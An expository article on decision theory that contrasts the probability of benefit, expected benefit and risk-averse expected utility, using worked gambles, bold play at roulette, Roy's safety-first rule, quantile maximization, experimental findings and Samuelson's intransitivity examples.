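# Chance of benefit and expected benefit in choices under risk

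## Three ways to score a gamble

Decision theory studies how to choose well, often when the outcomes are uncertain. A patient may consider an operation that usually helps but occasionally kills. An investor may consider a company that will probably fail. A developer or a government may consider releasing a powerful AI system that would probably do a great deal of good but might do irreversible harm. People facing such choices often summarize the possibilities in one number, and three are in common use: the probability that things turn out better, the average amount by which they turn out better, and the value of the whole prospect to someone who dislikes risk. These can rank the same options differently, which raises the question of which one a given person should use, and when.

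### Chance of benefit and expected benefit

In this literature, a gamble is any option with an uncertain outcome, even if no money is involved. A complete description of a gamble lists its possible outcomes and the probability of each. An outcome counts as a benefit or a harm by comparison with a baseline, usually what would happen if the chooser declined the gamble. This section uses X for the difference between the outcome and the baseline, so X is positive for a gain and negative for a loss.

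The chance of benefit, P(X > 0), is the total probability of all outcomes that beat the baseline, regardless of the size of the improvement. The expected benefit, E[X], is the sum of all gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability. "Expected" is a technical term, since the expected benefit may be an amount that the gamble never pays. Expected benefit is the older standard. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli began *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954, translated from a Latin paper of 1738) by reporting that mathematicians had always agreed to value gambles this way.

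Two mirror-image gambles show how far apart the measures can be.

| | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | +10 with probability 90%, −200 with probability 10% | +200 with probability 10%, −10 with probability 90% |
| Chance of benefit | 90% | 10% |
| Expected benefit | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 | 0.1 × 200 − 0.9 × 10 = +11 |

Anyone who sells A to someone else holds B. Over a thousand rounds, the buyer of A would win about 900 times but end up about 11,000 worse off. Even a risk-neutral chooser, who cares only about the average, turns down A and accepts B.

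The pattern is familiar in finance. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Nassim Taleb (2019) describes a trader who confidently tells his manager that the market will go up. The manager then checks the firm's positions and is angry to find that the trader has bet on a fall. The trader's answer and his bet were consistent, because he thought a rise was more likely but that a fall, if it came, could be very large. Owning the market was something like gamble A, and betting against it was something like gamble B. Venture capital also resembles gamble B, and Taleb adds that an option contract can be attractive even if its chance of ever paying off is less than one in a thousand. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of a wealthy publisher, who can expect a book to fail and still be glad to publish it because of the small chance of a windfall.

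The two measures differ in all these cases because the outcomes are lopsided. O'Hagan and Stevens (2002), in *The probability of cost-effectiveness*, worked this out for medical treatments. Their X is the net benefit to a randomly chosen patient from switching to a new treatment, which is the monetary value of the health gained minus the extra cost. If the distribution of X is symmetric about its average, as a bell curve is, the average is positive exactly when the chance of benefit exceeds one half. This is because half the probability lies on either side of the average, so an average above zero puts more than half of the probability above zero.

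Skewed distributions have no such guarantee. In one of O'Hagan and Stevens's examples, 68.2% of patients gain from the new treatment, but the average net benefit is −1 because a minority do much worse. In another, only 41.4% gain, but the average is +0.2 because an appreciable share of those who gain do so by 2 or more, while nobody loses more than 1.

Symmetry makes the two measures agree only about the sign of the benefit, so they can still rank options differently. An option whose benefit follows a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.43 has a 99% chance of benefit. If the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 200, the chance is only about 60%. An option can be very likely to bring a benefit that is hardly worth having, which is why O'Hagan and Stevens warn that a figure of 0.99 could mislead policy makers.

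Differences in spread can cause the same problem when there are several options. Epstein (2019), in *Beyond the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve*, simulated seven treatments for severe varicose veins. One of them could never have the highest average net benefit at any price put on health, yet it came first in a third of the simulations at £20,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (a year of life in full health). Above £65,000, it was the treatment most likely to come first. Its chance of coming first does not show that it also came fifth or worse in more than a quarter of the £20,000 simulations.

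The gap grows when the rare outcomes have no typical size. If losses follow a power law with tail index α, the chance of a loss greater than K shrinks in proportion to K^(−α). Taleb shows that, for large K, multiplying this chance by K underestimates the expected loss from such events by a factor of α/(α − 1). The factor is 1.5 when α is 3, and about 7.7 when α is 1.15, a value he uses in one illustration. A well-calibrated forecast of whether a disaster will happen may therefore be a poor guide to how large the loss will be.

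A small change in the baseline can also reverse how two gambles rank by chance of benefit, while leaving their ranking by expected benefit unchanged. Suppose that declining both A and B would bring a sure 12 instead of nothing. Each possible result is now worth 12 less by comparison, so the expected benefits drop to −23 for A and −1 for B, and B is still ahead by 22. But A's chance of benefit falls from 90% to zero, because even its good outcome is now worse than declining, while B's stays at 10%.

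### Utility, and what a gamble is worth to a cautious chooser

The average also has a weakness, because it counts every unit of gain the same, no matter who receives it or how much they already have. Bernoulli observed that a pauper holding a ticket with even odds of 20,000 ducats or nothing would be wise to sell it for 9,000, while a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. The worth of a gamble must therefore depend on how useful the money is to the person who gets it. He proposed averaging the utility of the outcomes instead of the outcomes themselves, and assumed that the utility of each small addition to a person's wealth is inversely proportional to the wealth they already have.

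Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the chooser, and expected utility is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The distances between the numbers matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain. If walking dry without an umbrella has utility 10, carrying an umbrella 5 and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4.

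The standard way to find such distances, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is to offer gambles. For example, someone might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. If Cardiff has utility 1 and Amsterdam 0, and this person finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 0.75. Utilities found this way already reflect how the person feels about taking chances, so ranking gambles by average utility can give the opposite order from ranking them by average money or years of life.

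A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure outcome that the chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. It expresses expected utility in the same units as the outcomes. A risk-averse chooser prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, so their certainty equivalent is below that average. *Attitudes Towards Risk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, explains that being risk-averse is the same as having a utility curve that flattens as wealth rises, so that a loss takes away more utility than an equal gain adds.

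How quickly the curve flattens is a matter of degree, and economists often describe it with a single number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written here as γ (gamma). If γ stays the same at every level of wealth x, the utility function is

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or u(x) = ln x when γ = 1.

An extra unit of wealth then adds x^(−γ) to utility. The last column of the table gives the certainty equivalent of a coin flip that doubles or halves one's wealth.

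| γ | Utility of wealth x | Worth of one more unit once wealth has doubled | Certainty equivalent of the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | x | unchanged | 125% of present wealth |
| 1 (logarithmic) | ln x | one half | 100% |
| 2 | −1/x | one quarter | 80% |

Constant relative risk aversion has the convenient consequence that gambles over a given fraction of wealth look the same to rich and poor.

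A gamble might offer a 60% chance of tripling one's wealth and a 40% chance of losing nine tenths of it. The chance of benefit is 60%. Average final wealth is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.84 times present wealth, an expected gain of 84%. By both of the simpler measures, this is a good gamble.

For somebody with logarithmic utility the sum is different. Setting present wealth at 1, so that its utility is ln 1 = 0, expected utility is

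0.6 × ln 3 + 0.4 × ln 0.1 = 0.659 − 0.921 = −0.262,

and the sure wealth with that utility is e^(−0.262), or about 0.77. The gamble is worth only about 77% of what the chooser has already. Bernoulli reached such figures without taking logarithms, by raising each level of final wealth to the power of its probability and multiplying: 3^0.6 × 0.1^0.4 = 0.77.

The result arises because one loss of nine tenths slightly outweighs two triplings (0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9). Somebody who staked everything on this gamble ten times, and had the six wins and four losses that the odds suggest, would finish with about 7% of the starting sum. The average over all possible runs of ten is a gain of more than 400-fold, but almost all of that average comes from a few very lucky runs.

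Some risk-averse people would accept the gamble. It is worth taking if γ is below about 0.8, but at γ = 2 it is worth only 24% of present wealth.

### Why a high chance of benefit is not caution

A cautious person worries about how bad the bad outcomes are, and the chance of benefit, P(X > 0), doesn't measure that. In gamble A, the chance of benefit would still be 90% if the loss were 2,000 instead of 200. Rules for maximizing the chance of a gain are therefore not necessarily prudent, although they can sound conservative because they seem to suit people who would rather be fairly sure of a gain than chase a high average.

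For a chooser with logarithmic utility and a wealth of 250, gamble B is worth about +6, somewhat less than its average of +11. Gamble A is worth about −30, far below its average of −11. The two gambles have the same variance, but A is discounted more because its rare outcome would take away four fifths of the chooser's wealth. Risk aversion therefore strengthens the preference for B, even though B has only a 10% chance of benefit. No risk-averse maximizer of expected utility would accept A at any level of wealth, because a certainty equivalent cannot exceed the average and A's average is negative.

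The mistake is understandable, because a chooser with logarithmic utility and wealth below about 74 would refuse B, as would someone who went by its low chance of benefit. But this agreement is a coincidence. The first chooser refuses because a likely loss of 10 is large relative to their wealth, and would accept the same gamble if they were richer.

Health economists commonly plot the probability that a treatment is worth its cost. *Handling Uncertainty in Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Sendi, Matter-Walstra and Schwenkglenks, 2021) repeats the criticism that this curve ignores risk aversion. It offers an alternative, which divides the expected net benefit by a measure of how often, and how far, results fall below the average. In a hypothetical comparison of two health programmes, the more expensive one became preferable on this alternative once a quality-adjusted life-year was valued at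 $9,600, but on the probability curve only at $13,333. Between those values, a decision maker who guarded against bad results in this way would choose the programme less likely to be better value for money.

### For whom, and when

O'Hagan and Stevens argue that a health service choosing a treatment for its whole population should go by the average, because it pays the total cost and gets the total benefit, each of which is the average multiplied by the number of patients. They think the average is just as relevant to a single patient, because a likely gain may hide a risk of a very bad outcome. This is a good argument against relying on the chance of benefit, but it doesn't show that an average of money or health is enough for someone who faces the gamble only once and couldn't recover from a bad result.

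The penalty for risk also depends on the size of the stake relative to wealth. Bernoulli considered a player with 100 ducats who stakes 50 on a fair, even bet. By his rule, the player's position is then worth √(50 × 150), or less than 87 ducats, so taking the bet is equivalent to losing more than 13. For a player with 200 ducats, the same bet is equivalent to losing little more than 6. The penalty keeps shrinking as the stake becomes smaller relative to wealth. To a logarithmic chooser with 100,000 units, gambles A and B are worth −11.02 and +10.98, almost exactly their averages.

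For small stakes, then, it matters little whether one uses the average or expected utility. The choice matters more when a loss would take a large part of what the chooser has, when the gamble comes only once, or when other people will bear the result. Even then, some philosophers do not accept expected utility as the final standard, and defend rules such as risk-weighted expected utility, which gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.

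## Choosing the gamble most likely to bring a gain

Choosing the option with the highest chance of benefit is one version of a more general rule, which is to set a target and choose the option most likely to reach it. In this version, the target is just above the baseline. Other targets include the amount a firm must pay its creditors on Friday and the 40 marks a student needs to pass. Whether the rule is sensible depends mostly on how much reaching the target matters to the chooser compared with differences in outcome above or below it.

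### The utility function behind a target

Someone who cares only about reaching a target t is maximizing expected utility, with a utility function that consists of a single step:

u(x) = 1 if x ≥ t, and u(x) = 0 if x < t.

If utility is 1 when the final outcome X reaches the target t and 0 when it falls short, average utility is 1 × P(X ≥ t) + 0 × P(X < t), which is the chance of reaching the target. Choosing the gamble most likely to reach the target is therefore consistent with expected utility theory. But this utility function adds no value for landing far above the target, and it treats a near miss and total ruin as equally bad.

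The ranking of two gambles can then depend entirely on the target. Suppose a person with 250 units must take either gamble A from the previous section (a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 200) or gamble B (a 10% chance of gaining 200 and a 90% chance of losing 10).

| Target for final wealth | Chance of reaching it with A | Chance of reaching it with B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or less | 100% | 100% |
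| above 50, up to 240 | 90% | 100% |
| above 240, up to 260 | 90% | 10% |
| above 260, up to 450 | 0% | 10% |

A is the better choice only when the target is within about 10 units of present wealth. Choosing by the chance of benefit means using a target in that range. Someone with a target below or above it would choose B.

The step in the utility function also makes people extremely cautious once they have reached the target and extremely reckless when they are below it. A person who has 120 and needs 100 would turn down a 99% chance of winning a million if it came with a 1% chance of losing 21, because declining the gamble guarantees that they still have enough. A person who has 80 and needs 100 would turn down a sure gain of 19 in favour of a 1% chance of gaining 20 and a 99% chance of losing everything.

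### Bold play in an unfavourable game

In the 1960s the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how someone should gamble to reach a target sum of money. The problem is often told as the story of a debtor who will be killed unless he repays a loan in full, and whose only source of money is a casino. In the simplest version, called red-and-black, he can stake any amount he has, winning an equal amount with probability w and losing the stake otherwise. According to *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities*, when w is one half or less, he can do no better than "bold play", which means always staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

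Suppose a gambler has $25, needs $100, and bets on red at an American roulette wheel, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red. Playing boldly, he stakes all $25, and if he wins, he stakes all $50. His chance of winning both bets and reaching $100 is (18/38)², or 22.4%. He would be much less likely to reach $100 with smaller stakes, even though they look more careful.

| Plan | Average total staked | Chance of reaching $100 |
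|---|---|---|
| Bold play | $49 | 22.4% |
| $5 each time | $293 | 9.6% |
| $1 each time | $474 | 0.03% |

The differences in the last column follow from those in the middle one. Each plan ends with either $0 or $100, so the debtor's average final wealth is $100 times his chance of success. The casino keeps an average of 5.26 cents of every dollar staked, so his average final wealth is also $25 minus 5.26% of his average total stake. His chance of success is therefore highest when he stakes as little as possible in total, and a few large bets add up to less than hundreds of small ones.

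Longer odds can help even more. *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos* (Chen et al.) gives the general condition. For a bet that pays r times the stake, no way of staking on that bet does better than bold play if the chance of winning is at most 1/(1 + r). A single number in roulette meets this condition, since it pays 35 times the stake and wins one time in 38. If the debtor bets on a single number, each time staking just enough to reach $100 with a win, his first stake is $2.14 and he can bet ten times before his money is nearly gone. His chance of success is about 24%, slightly better than on red.

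When the chance of winning each bet, w, is at least one half, the advice reverses and the best plan is to stake one unit at a time, a result that *Two-person red-and-black* credits to Ross. With 20 winning pockets out of 38, the debtor would have a 92.8% chance of reaching $100 by staking $1 at a time, but only a 27.7% chance by playing boldly. Repetition turns a small edge into a high chance of coming out ahead. This is also the background to the economist Paul Samuelson's puzzle about a colleague who refused one favourable bet but would have taken a hundred.

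According to the probability website Random Services, the chance of success with bold play depends only on the ratio of the starting sum to the target, so a gambler is as likely to turn $250 into $1,000 as $25 into $100. With $1 stakes, turning $250 into $1,000 is far less likely than turning $25 into $100.

The result also may not hold if the casino caps the stake. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972) showed in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* that if the cap is the target divided by a whole number, such as $20 for a target of $100, the gambler should still bet as boldly as the cap allows. With a $22 cap and the same target, this is not necessarily best.

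Bold play on red costs the debtor $2.56 on average, so anyone who judged by expected benefit would keep the $25, as would anyone risk-averse. The debtor is right to play only because $25 is no use to him. A tourist who merely thought it would be nice to go home with $100 could be modeled with the same utility function, but he would lack that justification because he could still use the $25.

### Safety first

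Targets can also make people cautious. In *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, Zeisberger (2022) traces the idea of maximizing the chance of success to the economist A. D. Roy, who published a "safety first" rule for investors in 1952. Roy's investor sets a disaster level d and tries to make an outcome at or below it as unlikely as possible. An investor who knows only the average return m and the standard deviation σ can't calculate that probability exactly. But when m is above d, Chebyshev's inequality shows that the probability is at most σ²/(m − d)², so Roy proposed choosing the investment with the largest (m − d)/σ.

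Except for outcomes exactly at the disaster level, minimizing the chance of disaster is the same as maximizing the chance of ending above that level. Roy's rule is therefore bold play's rule with a different threshold. Roy's investor is prudent because the disaster level is normally well below the investor's present position.

An investor is choosing between two funds whose returns follow bell curves. The first has an average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the second has an average of 5% and a standard deviation of 3%. If disaster means losing 10% or more, the first fund has a 3.6% chance of it and the second less than one in a million, so an investor who follows safety first would choose the second. But a pension scheme might need a return above 6% to pay the pensions it has promised. The first fund has a 42% chance of falling short of that and the second a 63% chance,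 so a scheme following the same rule would choose the first, riskier fund.

Safety first, like the step function, takes no account of size. An investor who follows it would accept any increase in the size of a possible disaster to make one slightly less likely. The rule is reasonable if all outcomes below the line are about equally bad, as they may be for somebody who would be bankrupt in any of them, but it is a poor one if losses below the line can keep growing.

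### Medians and other quantiles

A chooser can reverse the rule by fixing a probability instead of a target. The median, which splits the distribution in half, is the 50% quantile, and the 5% quantile separates the worst twentieth of the possibilities from the rest. A quantile maximizer picks a probability λ and chooses the option with the highest λ-quantile. The economist Charles Manski analysed this rule in 1988.

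If the chance of benefit exceeds one half, the median gain is positive, because less than half of the probability lies at or below zero. In most ordinary cases the converse also holds. But ranking options by median gain can give a different order from ranking them by chance of benefit. A 60% chance of gaining 100, with a loss of 1 otherwise, has a median gain of 100, while a 90% chance of gaining 1, with the same possible loss, has a median gain of 1 but is more likely to bring a gain.

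A quantile maximizer's choice between gambles A and B depends on λ. The median of A is +10 and that of B is −10, so a median maximizer prefers A. At the 5% quantile, A's result is −200 and B's is −10. At the 95% quantile, A's is +10 and B's is +200. Very pessimistic and very optimistic quantile maximizers would therefore both choose B, and only those who maximize a quantile near the middle would choose A.

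Quantiles are attractive because they need only a ranking of the outcomes. In the umbrella example of the previous section, a median maximizer would therefore take the umbrella under either set of utilities, because with a 60% chance of rain the median result of leaving it at home is getting wet. But the median, like the chance of benefit, does not depend on how large A's rare loss is.

Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, argue that statisticians have no compelling reason to judge their methods only by average performance, as they have since Abraham Wald's work in 1950. They do defend the requirement that methods respect stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of outcome, and more likely to reach some. Equivalently, all its quantiles are at least as high, and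 some are higher.

Ranking gambles by a target or a quantile therefore never puts a dominated gamble strictly above the one that dominates it, but it can rank the two equally. Someone who cares only about getting at least 100 is indifferent between a sure 100 and a sure million. A sensible person would need a second criterion to break such ties, and it is hard to see why that criterion should matter only when there is a tie.

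### When the target is uncertain

The step function looks extreme partly because it assumes that the chooser knows the target exactly. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, showed that if the target is random and independent of the gamble, the chance of reaching it is an ordinary expected utility, with a curve instead of a step as the utility function.

Let V be the uncertain target and let U(x) be the probability that V is no higher than x. If the gamble pays x, the chance of having met the target is U(x). Averaging over everything that the gamble X might pay gives

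P(X ≥ V) = E[U(X)],

which is the expected utility of X for a chooser whose utility function is U. The argument also works in reverse. A bounded utility function that rises continuously from its lowest to its highest value can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and it then has all the properties of a cumulative probability distribution. So any chooser with such a function behaves like somebody trying to beat an uncertain target.

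The simplest case is a target that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. An outcome of 7 reaches it with a probability of 70%, and an outcome of 3 with a probability of 30%. For gambles that pay between 0 and 10, the chance of reaching the target is therefore the average payoff divided by 10. An even chance of 9 or 1 reaches it with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, the same as a sure 5. If the target were known to be 5, the sure 5 would be certain to reach it and the gamble would have only an even chance. If the target were known to be 6, the gamble would still have an even chance, but the sure 5 would fall short.

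The same thing happens with gambles A and B. For the person with 250 units and a target spread evenly between 50 and 450, A has a 47.25% chance of success and B a 52.75% chance. B, which has the higher average, is now more likely to reach the target, although A was far more likely to do so when the target was at the baseline.

Under Castagnoli and Li Calzi's reading, the difference in utility between x and a slightly higher y is the chance that the target lies between them, which is the chance that the improvement turns failure into success. A risk-averse chooser thinks low targets are more likely than high ones, so the first few units are more likely to matter than later ones. For example, if the chance that the target is no higher than x is √(x/10), a sure 5 succeeds 71% of the time and the even gamble between 9 and 1 only 63%.

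A target that is most likely to lie close to present wealth would give an S-shaped curve, steepest near present wealth and flatter on both sides. Castagnoli and Li Calzi note that experiments have found a similar shape when people think in terms of gains and losses. Prospect theory, the model of actual choices that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, also has an S-shaped curve.

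The result only partly resolves the disagreement between people who favour the chance of success and those who favour expected utility. It does not establish what the target is or why a chooser should think in terms of targets. Castagnoli and Li Calzi offer three interpretations of V: the value of walking away from the decision, a ruin threshold that the chooser does not know precisely, and a standard of what it would be fair to expect. They admit that none is completely convincing. The equivalence also covers only utility that is bounded above and below over the outcomes in question, so logarithmic utility qualifies over a limited range of wealth but not over all possible levels.

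The chance of beating a benchmark also depends on how the two returns move together. Suppose a fund returns 10 or 0 with equal probability, and its manager must beat an index that returns 9 or −1 with equal probability. If the two are independent, the fund wins 75% of the time. If they rise and fall together, it always wins, and if they move in opposite directions, it wins half the time. The fund's own returns have the same probabilities in all three cases, so no utility function over those returns could explain a preference among them. When the target is whatever another option would have paid, pairwise comparisons can even form a cycle, in which A will probably beat B, B will probably beat C, and C will probably beat A.

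### Do people choose this way?

Experiments suggest that many people give the overall chance of winning more weight than the sizes of the gains and losses would justify. Payne (2005), in *It is Whether You Win or Lose*, asked people to imagine owning a gamble with five equally likely results: +$100, +$50, $0, −$25 and −$50. They could then add money to one of the results. Adding it to the $0 result raises the chance of a gain from 40% to 60%, while adding it to the $100 result leaves the chance at 40%.

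The 375 respondents in the first study were most sensitive to improvements that made a gain more likely or a loss less likely. In a second study, 151 respondents still wanted to reduce the chance of a loss when doing so lowered the expected value. The second finding is more telling because when two improvements have equal probabilities and add equal amounts, a risk-neutral person can choose either without lowering the expected value.

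Venkatraman, Payne and colleagues (2009), in *Separate Neural Mechanisms Underlie Choices and Strategic Preferences in Risky Decision Making*, used a similar task in two behavioural experiments, with 128 and 71 young adults, and a brain-imaging experiment with 23. Participants chose, for example, whether to add $20 to a middle result, which made winning more likely, or to the largest loss. In about 70% of the imaging trials where the options had equal expected values, participants chose the improvement that maximized the chance of winning. Someone with ordinary risk-averse utility would have preferred to reduce the largest loss, since an extra $20 is most useful when one has least.

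The participants took some account of averages, because their choices shifted when one improvement had a higher expected value. How often they maximized the chance of winning ranged from almost never to nearly always, and a person's rate in one half of the trials predicted their rate in the other half reasonably well (a correlation of 0.61). The 70% average therefore combines different people and strategies.

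Eye-tracking evidence supports the idea that the rule is a shortcut. Venkatraman, Payne and Huettel (2014), in *An overall probability of winning heuristic for complex risky decisions*, used choices and eye tracking across three studies and concluded that people often use the rule for complicated gambles that mix gains and losses, though how often depends on the person and the context. In *The Rational Adolescent*, Kwak, Payne and colleagues analysed the choices and gaze of 33 young adults and 20 adolescents choosing among gambles with three equally likely results. Participants who looked at fewer numbers were more likely to maximize the chance of winning. Adolescents examined the gambles more thoroughly than adults, used the rule less, and more often chose to reduce the largest loss.

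How people learn the odds also affects how often they choose the gamble most likely to win. Yoon, Vo and Venkatraman (2017), in *Variability in Decision Strategies Across Description-based and Experience-based Decision Making*, had 69 students choose among three gambles at a time. When the screen listed the results and probabilities, students picked the gamble most likely to win 57% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. When they had to learn by drawing sample results, the figure fell to 42%. This gamble was the middle option, but a general taste for middle options does not explain the preference, because students chose the middle option only 36% of the time when it was no more likely to win than the others.

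In another study, with 47 students, some of the gambles had different expected values. When the gambles were described to them, students chose the one with the highest expected value only 30% of the time, no better than chance. When they learned about the gambles from samples, the average they had experienced became the strongest predictor of their choices. This suggests that people follow the rule partly because a table of numbers makes it easier to count the winning entries than to add everything up.

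Zeisberger tested whether the pattern holds in simpler problems. In one experiment, 141 students chose between two lotteries, each with four equally likely outcomes in euros.

| | Results | Chance of a loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | −45, +0.50, +1, +52 | 25% | 2.13 |
| Second lottery | −40, −1, −0.50, +56 | 75% | 3.63 |

The second lottery has a higher average, a smaller worst loss and a larger best gain, yet 68.8% of the students chose the first. Zeisberger then shifted the small middle results by a euro or two around zero so that both lotteries had the same chance of a loss. The share choosing the first lottery fell to 41.8% when both had a 75% chance of a loss, and to 51.1% when both had a 25% chance.

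A less extreme model than the pure step can explain such choices. Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, add a bonus for the overall chance of success and a penalty for the overall chance of failure to an ordinary expected utility, and show that this is equivalent to a utility function with a jump at the target. In Zeisberger's example, the first lottery pays €1.50 less on average, but its chance of winning is 50 percentage points higher. A chooser who otherwise goes by the average would therefore prefer it if being on the right side of zero is worth more than €3 in itself.

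The preference persisted with repetition. When 47 participants knew the odds, they chose the lottery with the lower chance of loss 74.3% of the time in the first ten of 50 rounds and 72.9% in the last ten. When another 54 participants had to discover the odds themselves, the share rose from 53.0% to 61.8%, a weaker result that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

In an investment experiment, 74 participants each saw only one lottery and decided how much of their money to put into it over 25 rounds. In the last ten rounds, those whose lottery had the lower chance of loss invested 67.8% of their wealth, while the others invested 38.5%. Over the 25 rounds combined, the less popular lottery stochastically dominated the more popular one, so no increasing utility function over final wealth could justify preferring the more popular one. Participants probably favored it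 partly because they miscalculated the returns. When Zeisberger later asked what full investment would have produced, the median answer for the popular lottery was 24.5 Swiss francs, when the correct figure was 22.0. For the other lottery, the median answer was 23.0 and the correct figure was 29.9.

Other results give less support to the idea of a special target at zero. *No aspiration to win?* (2015) reports two experiments that looked for a jump in utility at zero, using both simple and complex lotteries, and neither found one. The combined results fitted prospect theory, but they would also fit a population whose members have different targets. Zeisberger notes that these experiments elicited certainty equivalents rather than choices between lotteries. Pricing a gamble may draw more attention to the amounts than choosing does, although the investment experiment found a strong effect without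 any side-by-side comparison.

Prospect theory is also hard to rule out in *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles*. Participants largely ignored the amounts and chose the lottery with the higher chance of winning, but a version of prospect theory in which larger amounts add very little value predicted their choices equally well. There is fairly good evidence that people give the chance of winning extra weight in many tasks, especially when they read the odds from a table, but much weaker evidence that they do so because crossing zero itself matters to them.

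### Real thresholds

The rule is most reasonable when the outcome has only two values. Manski and Tetenov prove that if a loss can take only two values in each possible state of the world, comparing options by their probabilities of error rules out exactly the same options as comparing their averages or their whole distributions. A candidate for a single seat is close to this position, because losing by one point and losing by ten both leave the candidate without the seat. A candidate who is behind late in a campaign therefore has good reason to try something risky that would be foolish for the leader. A patient who will die without a particular level of improvement, or an animal that must find enough food to survive the night, may also be right to prefer a small chance of getting enough to a reliable gain that is too small.

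Solvency is a less simple case, because a gamble to become solvent usually puts other people's money at risk. Suppose that a company has 80 in assets and owes 100. It can keep the 80, or take a gamble with a 20% chance of ending with 120 and an 80% chance of ending with 20. Only the gamble gives it a chance of becoming solvent, so the owners can correctly say that taking it maximizes the company's chance of survival. If they are not personally liable for the debt, the gamble also raises their average payoff from 0 to 4, but it lowers the creditors' average payoff from 80 to 36.

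Even a real threshold is often uncertain. The company may not know exactly how much its creditors will demand, and a bank might lend it the last few units. If the shortfall could fall anywhere in a wide range, every additional unit has some chance of being decisive, and Castagnoli and Li Calzi's argument again gives a smooth utility curve.

"Better than the baseline" is seldom a threshold of this kind. For most patients, a slightly helpful treatment is only a little better than a slightly harmful one, while gaining ten years of life is far better than gaining a week. Maximizing the chance of benefit gives full weight to the first difference and none to the second.

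## The chance that one option turns out better than another

Sometimes the target to beat is the result of another option. A person choosing between two jobs, two drugs or two investments may choose the one that will probably turn out better. If one option is a sure amount, this rule is the same as choosing by the chance of benefit, with the sure amount as the baseline. If both are uncertain, the rule has faults that choosing by a fixed target does not have.

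Samuelson, in *Risk and Uncertainty*, his 1963 article about the colleague who refused one bet but would have taken a hundred, stated the rule as an axiom and then rejected it. By this axiom, a person should choose A over B if

P(A's gain > B's gain) > 1/2.

At first the axiom seems to explain the colleague's answer. Each bet was a coin toss that would pay him $200 or cost him $100. A single toss gives an even chance of coming out ahead, which the axiom ranks level with not playing. Over a hundred tosses he would come out ahead if he won at least 34, and the chance of that is more than 99.9%. But two tosses already give a 75% chance of a gain, because one win more than covers one loss, and the colleague said he would refuse two. (Samuelson also proved that someone who would refuse the single bet at every relevant level of wealth can't consistently accept a series of them.)

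The axiom also ignores the size of the gains and losses. Samuelson's example is a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. Under the axiom, this bet is better than declining, yet Samuelson thought that few people could accept it and that few of those would. The bet has an average gain of $20,000, so a risk-neutral person would take it, but someone with logarithmic utility would take it only with a fortune of at least about $25 million. Under the axiom, the bet is worth taking whatever the person's wealth, and would be even if the prize were one dollar and the possible loss still a million.

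### Cycles

Another objection, which Samuelson thought was fatal, is that the axiom can rank three options in a circle. He described such a case in words, and numbers are easy to supply.

| Option | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | +1 with probability 51%, −100 with probability 49% | −48.49 |
| Y | 0 for sure | 0 |
| Z | −1 with probability 51%, +100 with probability 49% | +48.49 |

X beats Y with probability 51%, and Y beats Z with probability 51%. If the axiom gave a consistent ranking, X would also be more likely than not to beat Z. But if X and Z are independent, X beats Z only when X pays +1 and Z pays −1, which has a probability of 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26%. Z beats X the other 74% of the time.

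Someone who owned Z and followed the axiom would pay a few cents to exchange it for Y, a few more to exchange Y for X, and a few more to exchange X for Z. They would then own Z again and have less money. If all three options were on offer at once, they could not settle on any of them, since each would probably turn out worse than one of the others. Ranking the options by their averages avoids this problem and puts Z first and X last, by wide margins.

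One way to avoid the circle is to compare all the options together and pick the one most likely to come first. This rule picks Z, which comes first whenever it pays +100, or 49% of the time, while X comes first 26% of the time and Y 25%. If X is withdrawn, Y also comes first in the cases where X did, which raises its chance to 51%. The choice then switches from Z to Y, even though the chooser was not going to take X.

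### How the outcomes line up

The 74% figure assumed that X and Z were independent. If they are two sides of one bet, so that Z pays −1 exactly when X pays +1, then X beats Z 51% of the time and the circle disappears. If instead their good results coincide as often as possible, Z beats X 98% of the time. The probabilities in the table are the same in each case. Only the pairing differs, meaning which result of one option occurs with which result of the other.

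Options A and B both pay according to a single roll of a die. A pays the number rolled. B pays one more than the number rolled, except that it pays 1 on a six.

| Roll | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B pays | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

B pays more than A five times in six. But each option pays every amount from 1 to 6 with equal probability, so a person who cares only about how much they receive has no reason to prefer either. B's five small advantages exactly offset its one large disadvantage. If A and B used separate dice, neither would be more likely to pay more.

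The same method produces a longer cycle. C pays one more than B, except that it pays 1 where B pays 6, and D is built from C in the same way. If this continues, each new option beats the previous one five times in six, and the sixth step leads back to A.
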